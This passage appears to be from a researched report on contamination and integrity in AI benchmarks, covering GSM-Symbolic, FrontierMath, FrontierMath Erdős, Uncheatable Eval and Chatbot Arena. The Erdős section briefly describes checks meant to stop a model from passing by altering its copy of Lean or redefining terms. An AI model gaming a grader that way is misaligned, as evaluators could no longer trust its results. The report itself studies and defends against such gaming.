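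Researchers who deliberately contaminate a model can compare it with its clean version. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) trained a small open model on 200 public science questions until it answered all of them correctly. It then scored 74% on 100 held-out questions of the same kind, a drop of 26 points. Before training, the model had scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the held-out ones. About 10 of the 26 points therefore came from the held-out questions being harder, which leaves roughly 16 for memorization. Training also raised the model's score on the held-out questions from 53% to 74%, and testing on new questions does not remove that gain.

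### How well memorization explains the drops

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to produce a given passage. Zhang and colleagues did this for the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned the test text a higher probability tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The paper's main text reports this figure as the correlation itself, which is fairly weak, but the abstract labels it *r*², which would mean a stronger link.

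Two exceptions, Llemma and Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, help explain why. Llemma assigned the GSM8K text a very high probability, but its score hardly dropped on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring taught it what GSM8K solutions look like without showing it the questions. A developer can also collect training problems that resemble a benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. Both practices raise the GSM8K score even when the training data contains no test questions.

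### Templates with new names and numbers

Apple's researchers took a cheaper route. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated new versions automatically. One of the originals is about a collection of 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The model has to find the number of balls, which is 14. The researchers made a template from a question like this as follows:

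1. They marked every name and number that could change.
2. They gave each number a range and each name a list of alternatives.
3. They wrote conditions that keep the question sensible. In this case the four kinds of toy must add up to the total, and in others a division must come out even.
4. A program checked that no original value was left in the template, and that the original values met the conditions and produced the original answer.
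5. The program drew new values to make 50 versions, and the researchers read ten of them.

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100, and each set contains one version of every question template. After testing models on the questions, the researchers reread any that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

The researchers tested 25 models, and most of them did better on the 100 originals than on the new versions. These are some of the scores:

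| Model | 100 originals | Average of 50 new sets | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 3.5 |

New numbers lowered the scores more than new names did. Scores also varied between the sets, and Gemma2-9b's best score was more than 12 points above its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one cause of the lower scores. They also drew a much broader conclusion, that language models imitate the reasoning in their training data and can't reason logically.

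A template also lets an evaluator adjust the difficulty. One question asks for the price of a phone call that gets cheaper after ten minutes. The researchers made it harder by adding a third rate and then a discount on large bills. With two extra clauses in each question, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 88.0% and Gemma2-9b-it's from 79.1% to 41.8%. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of test only produces variations on the same problems. A model that has learned to solve these 100 may have trouble with a different one.

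### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

Chance would produce much of the variation that surprised Mirzadeh and colleagues. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares that variation with the ordinary sampling error of a 100-question test. For a model that gets 79% right, the standard error is 4.1 points. Across 50 such tests, chance alone would put the best and worst scores about 18 points apart, which is more than Gemma2-9b's spread. The real sets vary less because they all use the same templates.

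The lower averages are harder to dismiss. The post on ICLR Blogposts finds weak evidence of a general decline when it takes groups of seven models together. When it treats the originals and the new questions as two separate samples, only four of the 25 models show a significant difference. Three did worse on the new questions, and Llama3-8b did better. Even this count may be too high, because someone probably copied figures into the wrong rows of Apple's results. Llama3-8b and gemma-7b have the same GSM-Symbolic scores and standard deviations as their chat versions, although their scores on the originals differ from those of the chat versions by 13 and 17 points.

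In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend a different test, under which most of the drops they show are significant. They concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. In their test, they treat the score on the 100 original questions as exact. But the original numbers are one of many possible versions of each question, so that score is subject to luck as well. Gemma2-9b's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above the average of its 50 new sets. That is unusual enough to suggest a real drop, but far weaker evidence than their test implies.

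The new questions also have larger numbers. In the published toy template, the total must be between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, so the template can't produce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. This seems to contradict the check in step 4. The post on ICLR Blogposts estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would do the three sums correctly 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points, but it is based on a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference is less than one point.

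Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall. They compared each original question with its own 50 versions to account for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, but for four of these the change was no longer significant once they allowed for the size of the numbers. Gemma-7b, which has the largest drop in Apple's table, was not among the eight, but its chat version was, which fits the suspicion of a copying error.

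The researchers then changed the worked examples in the prompt, for instance by having the model write a short program that does the arithmetic. This eliminated the drop in several models, for different reasons. They concluded that only two of the eight, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

The other 12 models may still have had inflated GSM8K scores, because a study with only 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of several points. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper on small benchmarks, warns that the usual error bars are much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. GSM-Symbolic is best read as evidence that some small models of 2024 had inflated GSM8K scores, though by less than Apple reported. It doesn't support a general claim that language models can't reason.

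In Apple's best-known experiment, researchers added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the added remark is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and another model's fell by 65 points.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, repeats the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. Scores dropped about as much as in 2024 on the full set, but only by 0 to 2 points on the remarks that passed the check, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 117 questions, the test can't rule out a drop of a few points, but it does rule out a large one. The models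 had mostly been acting on remarks that a sensible person might also have taken into account.

### Items that models write

CoEval, by Apartsin and Aperstein, is meant for people who need a test in their own field but have no questions. It starts from a one-line description, such as reasoning about drug interactions. A language model, called the teacher, turns this into a list of attributes, in this case the severity, the mechanism and the patient's situation. The software then divides the test evenly among the combinations of attributes, so that rare cases get as many questions as common ones. With 120 questions and 12 combinations, each combination would get at least ten.

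A teacher model writes the items, a reference answer for each, and a marking scheme. The models under test answer the items, and a panel of judge models from different companies marks the answers, so nobody has to write items or mark answers by hand. The software can give less weight to items on which all models score alike and to judges that disagree with the rest of the panel.

Apartsin and Aperstein call the items contamination-free. They compared 400 of them with 491 items from five public benchmarks and found no run of 13 words in common. This shows that the teacher didn't copy those 491 items, but the comparison didn't cover the rest of the five benchmarks, other benchmarks or the models' training data. The public items contained 110,784 different runs, an average of 226 each, so most of the runs must come from long texts such as news articles. A short science question has few or no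 runs of 13 words to match.

New wording also doesn't make a new problem. Suppose a teacher model writes a question in which Ana bakes three loaves for each of her two neighbours every Tuesday and Friday, and asks how many loaves she bakes in 52 weeks. This question has no run of 13 words in common with the one about James's letters, but both are solved by calculating 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Having memorized the letters problem word for word may not help a model answer the new question, but training on many problems of the same form will. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on half of MuSR and improved just as much on the other half.

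CoEval generates its items after the tested models have finished training, so those models can't have seen the exact text. They may still have seen the underlying problems, because the teacher model that writes the items also learned from the web, where old benchmarks are posted, and it can reword a familiar problem without anyone noticing.

Model-written items have other faults. In the LessWrong experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly instructed to write irrelevant remarks, but GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of the 945 it wrote. A second check, by Claude Opus, accepted about three times as many, so the true share of bad remarks is uncertain. People make mistakes too, and Scale AI discarded a third of the GSM1k drafts after the second person's answer didn't match. But CoEval has no human step to catch such errors. Its best evidence of accurate marking, a correlation of 0.86 with the correct answers,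 comes from 191 existing public questions rather than items that a teacher wrote.

### When the writer is related to the model under test

If the teacher and a tested model come from the same company, they probably share much of their training data, so they may have the same gaps and make the same errors. If the teacher's reference answer is wrong, a related model is more likely to give the same wrong answer and get credit for it, while an unrelated model that answers correctly loses the point. The teacher will also tend to write questions with topics and phrasing that are common in the shared data, which favors related models.

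To guard against a related bias in marking, CoEval can drop any judge from the same company as the model whose answer it is marking. When Apartsin and Aperstein did this, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule applies only to judges, so a company's model can still write the items on which CoEval tests that company's other models.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) offers a hint that models do better on questions they have written or reworded. GPT-4o reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, and six models answered both versions. The average score fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but GPT-4o's own score rose by 8.9 points, the largest gain of the six. With about 100 questions this may well be chance, and GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, lost 6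 points. A better test would compare the models' rankings on items that models from several companies wrote to the same specification. If each company's models do best on the items its own model wrote, the evaluator has found the bias and can average it out.

### How much a leak raises scores

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled the size of the leak by training small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

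Models that had seen up to about ten copies of the test problems in training did hardly better than models that had seen none. With around 100 copies, they came close to a perfect score, but only by reciting what they had memorized. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to practically zero, however many copies a model had seen.

Models had more trouble reciting long solutions than short ones, because a single wrong word can lead the model away from the memorized text. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Further training on new text also weakened recitation. These results suggest that a few stray copies of a test early in a long training run do little harm if the test requires long written solutions.

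The figure of 100 copies doesn't apply to commercial models, though. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and was far too weak to solve these problems by itself, so the experiment can't show how memory and skill work together. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and would be a tiny fraction of a leading developer's.

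Even a single copy of the test in the training data led the models to assign its text a higher probability than the researchers estimate any amount of clean training would have, although it didn't noticeably raise the models' scores. This may be why Llemma assigned such a high probability to GSM8K's text, yet its score hardly dropped on GSM1k.

### Looking for a leak from outside

Evaluators who can't see the training data sometimes search the web for the test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 MMLU questions and counted 13.8% as contaminated, meaning that the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. This method identifies questions a developer could have collected, but not whether the developer used them. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimated that contamination adds about 4 points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying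 the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring the effect.

Other methods, like that of Zhang and colleagues, look for text to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. Many closed models don't provide the access this requires, and ordinary text can also have high probability. Without that access, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a contaminated Llama-2 repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to leaked questions, while its answers to other questions varied more. But a model may also repeat an answer because the question is easy.

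An evaluator can also hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in, a method similar to OpenAI's recall probe for SWE-bench but simpler. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or the longest word in the question, and reported signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions. That figure is much too high to take at face value, because their baseline was random guessing from the whole vocabulary, and a good language model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases, which is stronger evidence of memorization, although some options, such as the next number in a series, are easy to guess.

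One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never filled a gap exactly and scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% that guessing would give. A fault in the program that reads the model's answers seems the more likely cause, though Reddy M and Karmakar see the result as an unusual form of memorization.

### Why equal scores don't prove a model clean

Some researchers try to make a leaked test usable again without writing new questions. They change how the model picks its words so that it can't recite memorized answers, then compare its average score with that of a version of the same model that hasn't seen the test. Hou and colleagues show that matching averages don't establish that this method has recovered the model's true ability, although these researchers conclude that they do.

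Suppose the clean model solves each of two questions half the time, while the treated model always solves one and never solves the other. Both models average 50%, so the gap is zero, but the treated model's solve rate is off by 50 points on each question. Hou and colleagues instead ask every question many times and average the absolute error on each. They also group the questions by how often the clean model solves them. Otherwise a treatment could score well by making the model fail everything, since a weak model fails many questions anyway. Earlier treatments had recovered much less by this measure than by the gap between averages.

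Their gap is between two versions of a model on the same questions. The gap between old and new questions is also a difference between averages, and it can be zero for a contaminated model for several reasons. The new questions may be a little easier, which hides the benefit of the leak. Training on the old questions may have helped just as much with the new ones. Or the model may be good enough to have solved the leaked questions anyway. In that case *m* equals *p* in the formula for a leak, so the inflation *c*(*m* − *p*) is zero even if every item has leaked.

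An auditor who only wants to know how well a model does school mathematics can ignore this last case, because the score is correct. But the case matters when checking a developer's claim that it kept the test out of its training data, because equal averages don't support that claim.

Templates let an evaluator check individual questions for memorization, because each original question has its own set of new versions. The evaluator can search for questions that a model solves in the original but mostly fails with other numbers of the same size. A few will turn up by chance, but a long list would be hard to explain without memorization. This works only if the model has not seen the new versions, and Apple has published both its templates and the 5,000 questions it generated from them.

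## FrontierMath: a private test paid for by a developer

An evaluator can keep its test items private from the start, rather than publish them as Apple did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, did this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the test in *FrontierMath* (November 2024). More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The problems had to be new and unpublished, with answers that a program could check and that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing. None of the six leading models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems. One participant describes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) how Epoch AI later flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write harder problems. Each answer had to be a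 single exact number of at least about 20 digits. The test could have hundreds of problems because the grader only has to compare two numbers for each one.

This format measures only part of what mathematicians do. A forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, argues that contests with numerical answers require rather different skills from writing proofs. A model can also reach the right number without doing the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and that let it skip many of the steps.

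### Who owned the questions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Only then did the public learn that OpenAI had paid for the test. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch AI contractor complained the following month that the mathematicians had been kept in the dark, and Epoch AI apologised. It then set out the terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

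- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- OpenAI had access to all the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would get only the statements.
- Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

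The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Many of them never heard this, and Epoch AI accepted the blame.

The statement also corrected an earlier claim by Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, that there was a held-out set OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI was still putting the set together, and OpenAI was going to see the questions. So nobody outside OpenAI had checked the 25% score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, acknowledged this at the time, though he personally believed the score was genuine.

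### Whether OpenAI used the problems

OpenAI's ownership and access are documented, but there is no direct evidence that the problems influenced its models. Critics worried that OpenAI could have trained a model on the problems, or tested many experimental versions of a model on them and kept the changes that raised the score. As with GSM8K, the second practice can inflate a score even if the training data contains no test items.

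Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. That agreement doesn't rule out using them to guide development. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. OpenAI has a reason to keep the problems out of its models' development, since hard problems that its models haven't seen are useful to it as well. But it also used the score to promote o3, and outsiders can't check either assurance.

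They can compare scores on the problems OpenAI had with scores on those it didn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1–3 are the original test, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI also funded:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

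A leak would raise the scores in the first column, and only the Tiers 1–3 result is in that direction. Neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 difference comes close, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, but it is the opposite of what a leak would cause. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern in Tier 4, where five of the eight problems it solved were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. There is no sign, then, that access helped OpenAI's models in Tier 4.

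The held-out set for Tiers 1–3 has only 50 problems, which is too few to settle the matter. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 36% to 64%.

The gap between OpenAI's scores on the 53 problems with withheld solutions and the other 237 has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so it must reach 15 points to be statistically significant. If access had raised OpenAI's score on the 237 problems by 10 points, this check would detect the increase only about one time in four. The increase would have to be about 21 points for an 80% chance of detection. Even if Epoch AI had withheld half of the 290 solutions, the increase needed would still be about 16 points.

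Epoch AI picked the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 at random, which strengthens the comparison because they should be as hard as the rest on average. Scale AI had to work to match difficulty in this way with GSM1k. But OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems, and its staff or its models could solve them. If it then used all 290 problems in development, its scores on both sets would rise and the gap between them would stay small. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are better protected, because OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions.

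### Errors in 42% of the problems

At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, but the true rate was far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the whole test by hand. The results, released on 12 June, are in the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 147 (42%). Seven of the 12 came from Tier 4, which originally had only 50 problems.

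All models scored higher on the new version of FrontierMath, but the rankings stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists it at 82.5% and 58.5% on the new one. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% and 88%. Its developer, Anthropic, had no access to the private problems, so a model can score this high without such access. This makes OpenAI's earlier scores more credible, but it doesn't rule out that access to the problems inflated them.

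The old version was a fairly good guide for choosing between models, but it badly understated how good they were at mathematics. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and guessed that this figure would level off below 70% even if all those models were run repeatedly. But only about 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 turned out to need no correction. Errors in the test were probably responsible for much of the apparent ceiling, though the match between the two figures may be partly a coincidence, since models could probably solve some of the faulty problems too.

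Such errors last longer when the problems are secret. Anyone could read SWE-bench's faulty items and object to them, and several groups did. Epoch AI had published only 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems. If a model from Anthropic or Google failed one of the others, the company couldn't read the problem to check whether the answer was right. OpenAI was the only developer that could. At the launch, Epoch AI promised more expert review and larger bounties for reporting errors, but outsiders could look for errors only in the problems they were allowed to read.

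The difficulty of the problems made this worse. While every model scored under 2%, errors in the answer key barely affected scores, and a failure was easy to attribute to a hard problem. The errors began to matter, and became easier to find, when models could solve most of the problems that had correct answer keys. An AI-assisted review is more likely to catch a wrong answer in the key if models disagree with it than if they make the same mistake, so models may still get credit for some wrong answers.

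The owner of a private test can reduce errors by having a second expert solve every problem without seeing the answer, as Scale AI did for GSM1k. This takes minutes per problem for school mathematics but could take days for FrontierMath, and some of its problems may be solvable by only a few people.

When FrontierMath launched, no model could solve more than one problem in 50. Less than two years later, the corrected test is saturated. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. LLM Reference lists a run by Epoch AI later that month in which GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41.

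### The case against private test owners

FrontierMath is an example of a wider problem that Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, describe. They grant that private tests are harder to leak and harder to game. Their worry is that the companies running them often do business with the developers they rank. Scale AI, for instance, sold training data to OpenAI and Cohere while publishing rankings that included both companies' models. Such a company has a reason to choose questions that suit its clients, and outsiders can't see the questions. (Maini works for DatologyAI, itself a data-curation company.)

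Bansal and Maini also argue that a ranking can be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. A data company hires people to write model answers for training, and may use the same people to judge answers in its tests. They will tend to like models that learned from their own writing. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two language models in place of two companies' staff:

1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered the same 10,000 instructions.
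2. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's.
3. Both copies answered 805 new questions.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to every question.

GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39.1% of the time. The gap is almost five standard errors, so it isn't chance. Changing the judge from GPT-4o to Claude turned a near tie into a clear win for the copy trained on Claude's answers.

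Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges are biased, and put the bias at 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. The experiment can't show that both are biased, because both figures come from the same 93-vote difference between the judges' totals, divided by different numbers. Perhaps Claude's copy was better and GPT-4o favoured its own, or perhaps the copies were equal and only Claude was biased. A panel of judges unconnected to either copy could have distinguished these cases. Two language models are also a crude substitute for a large and varied staff, and Bansal and Maini say they see no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

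The proposed remedies are to separate the people who supply training data from those who run tests, use several independent evaluators, and publish a statement of financial ties with every ranking. FrontierMath's answers are exact, so judges' taste doesn't affect the scores. Disclosing OpenAI's role at the launch would have let the mathematicians consider it when deciding whether to take part, and readers would have known how to treat the 25% score. But disclosure would not have shown whether OpenAI practised on the problems. To rule that out, Epoch AI would have had to keep the problems from OpenAI, and it is not obvious that a sponsor would pay for a test on those terms. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI.

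### Problems that nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems doesn't need to be secret, because there are no answers to leak. Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built one in August 2026. Bloom runs a website that collects questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He went through the 652 that were unsolved and chose those he thought most interesting and difficult, requiring that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The resulting test has 68 conjectures, all of them public (Adamczewski and Bloom 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

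There is no answer key, so the grader has to check the proof. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, and the model must prove or disprove it. The model has no internet access, but it can use Lean, mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. When it submits a proof, a checker in an isolated environment confirms that the proof is of exactly the right statement and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Lean's core program then verifies the whole proof from scratch. These checks prevent a model from passing by altering its own copy of Lean or redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

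The main remaining risk is that the Lean version of a conjecture doesn't match what the mathematicians meant. Other people had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures. AI translated the rest and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may exist. Such errors would be in public statements that any mathematician can read, unlike those in the original FrontierMath.

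Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its completed attempts and the other in all four, so it can clearly solve them reliably. On the single-attempt scores alone, its lead could easily be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 4% would have about a 6% chance of solving none.

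With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. It disproved one that Erdős made in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling each time gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is 2^(*n*−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, whatever *n* is.

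That solution doesn't count towards Astra's score, although Astra first produced it in the official run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had used the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. Some attempts therefore cost over $540. Adamczewski and Bloom later counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, and this one had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra was told during the run that it had more money left than it did, which may have changed how it paced its work.

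#### How long the problems stay clean

A model can't have seen a conjecture's solution in training if its training data ends before anyone solves the conjecture. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had already been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. None of the models tested so far had a published training cutoff later than June, so their scores are unaffected. For later models, Epoch AI plans to drop the conjectures solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

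This keeps the comparison clean but makes the test smaller and harder each time. All five conjectures that Astra solved are among the 17, so its official score on the remaining 51 would fall from 3% to zero. A later model that solved 3% of those 51 would be much better than Astra, but the percentages would not show it. The filter also relies on publication dates, so it does not remove a conjecture that a developer has solved in-house, and the developer can train on the unpublished proof.

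The test also misses a good deal of mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, which can take a huge amount of work. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model also gets no credit for partial progress or for finding a good question, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider the harder part of much research. The selection of problems reflects Erdős's and Bloom's tastes. Seven of them are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums.

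The First Proof project has people grade ordinary proofs instead of using Lean. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. In its second round, thirty experts refereed 39 submissions to ten problems. They could judge a proof's originality and clarity as well as its correctness, but they would have to repeat this work for each new model.

### Text published after training

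Few subjects have a stock of unsolved problems with checkable answers, but people publish new text every day. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) uses this text to test models without asking them questions. It measures how well a model predicts recent articles, stories, scientific papers and code.

Multiplying the probabilities that a model assigns to each successive piece of a passage gives *q*, the probability of the whole passage. A good predictor can also be used to compress a file, because likely text needs only a short code. In theory the passage takes −log₂ *q* bits, and without compression it takes 8 bits per byte. For a passage of *b* bytes:

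compression rate = 100 × (−log₂ *q*) / (8*b*)

A passage of 1,000 bytes normally takes 8,000 bits. If a model's predictions shrink it to 480 bits, the rate is 6%. A lower rate is better. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into pieces differently.

Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026. The best, Gemma-4-31B, had a compression rate of 6.0%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B had 8.6%. Models with lower rates on technical text tended to score higher on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because larger models are better at both tasks, and size alone accounts for about 92% of the variation in compression. MMLU's questions have also been public for years. It would be more useful to check whether compression predicts the results of a clean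 test among models of similar size.

The samples are clean only for models trained before the text appeared. This is hard to confirm from dates, because developers don't always state their cutoffs accurately and a newly posted document may copy an older one. Text that a language model helped to write is also a problem, because the same model or a closely related one will probably find it easy to predict. This could soon matter for the mathematics samples. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April. Tan and colleagues' remedy for ageing samples is to collect new ones regularly. This takes little work because nobody has to write questions or answers, but scores from different months are then based on different texts.

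A low compression rate is also weak evidence of how a model behaves towards users. Tan and colleagues restrict the test to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The test doesn't reward a true statement over a false one if the writer wrote the false one. Like other methods that rely on a model's probabilities, it can't be used on many closed models.

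## Chatbot Arena: a public ranking and the private tests behind it

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes. Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities launched it in May 2023. It soon became the best-known ranking of chatbots, and it is now a company, first named LMArena and later Arena. Visitors write the questions, so no developer owns them the way OpenAI owned the questions in FrontierMath. But developers could test many models there in private and choose which score the site published.

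### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or calls a tie. There is no answer key, so a vote records which answer the visitor preferred, which isn't always the correct one.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives every model a rating that accounts for the strength of its opponents. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, then:

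chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a long critical study of the site, work out how precise a rating is. For a model that meets opponents of about its own strength and receives *n* votes:

standard error = 347.4/√*n*

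The error is about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

Such a site is partly protected from contamination, because a developer can't train on questions that nobody has asked yet. But visitors often ask the same things, so training on one month's prompts can help a model on the next month's test, even though most of that test is new. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the developer Cohere, examined 197,217 conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models over about six months. Roughly 20% of an average month's prompts were duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

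### Twenty-seven private variants

The site also let developers test unreleased models under code names. It collected votes on each model, gave the developer the results, and published ratings only for models the public could use.

To find out who did this, Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected 5,864 pairs of answers from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had developed it. They counted 27 hidden models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from a university. Meta had another 16 in the site's ranking for questions about images. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants then released one model publicly, and it ranked second.

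A model's answer about its maker can be wrong. A few hidden models answered that they were ChatGPT, although their code names show that they were LMArena's own routers, which are programs that pass a prompt on to another model. But LMArena, which disputed much else in the study, did not dispute the count of 27.

Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 Maverick for ranking. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then tested the version that people could download, which ranked around 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged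 a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

The two Mavericks were different models, so the drop from second place to 32nd doesn't measure how much a developer gains just by choosing the luckiest of many scores, but that gain can be calculated.

### What the best of 27 scores is worth

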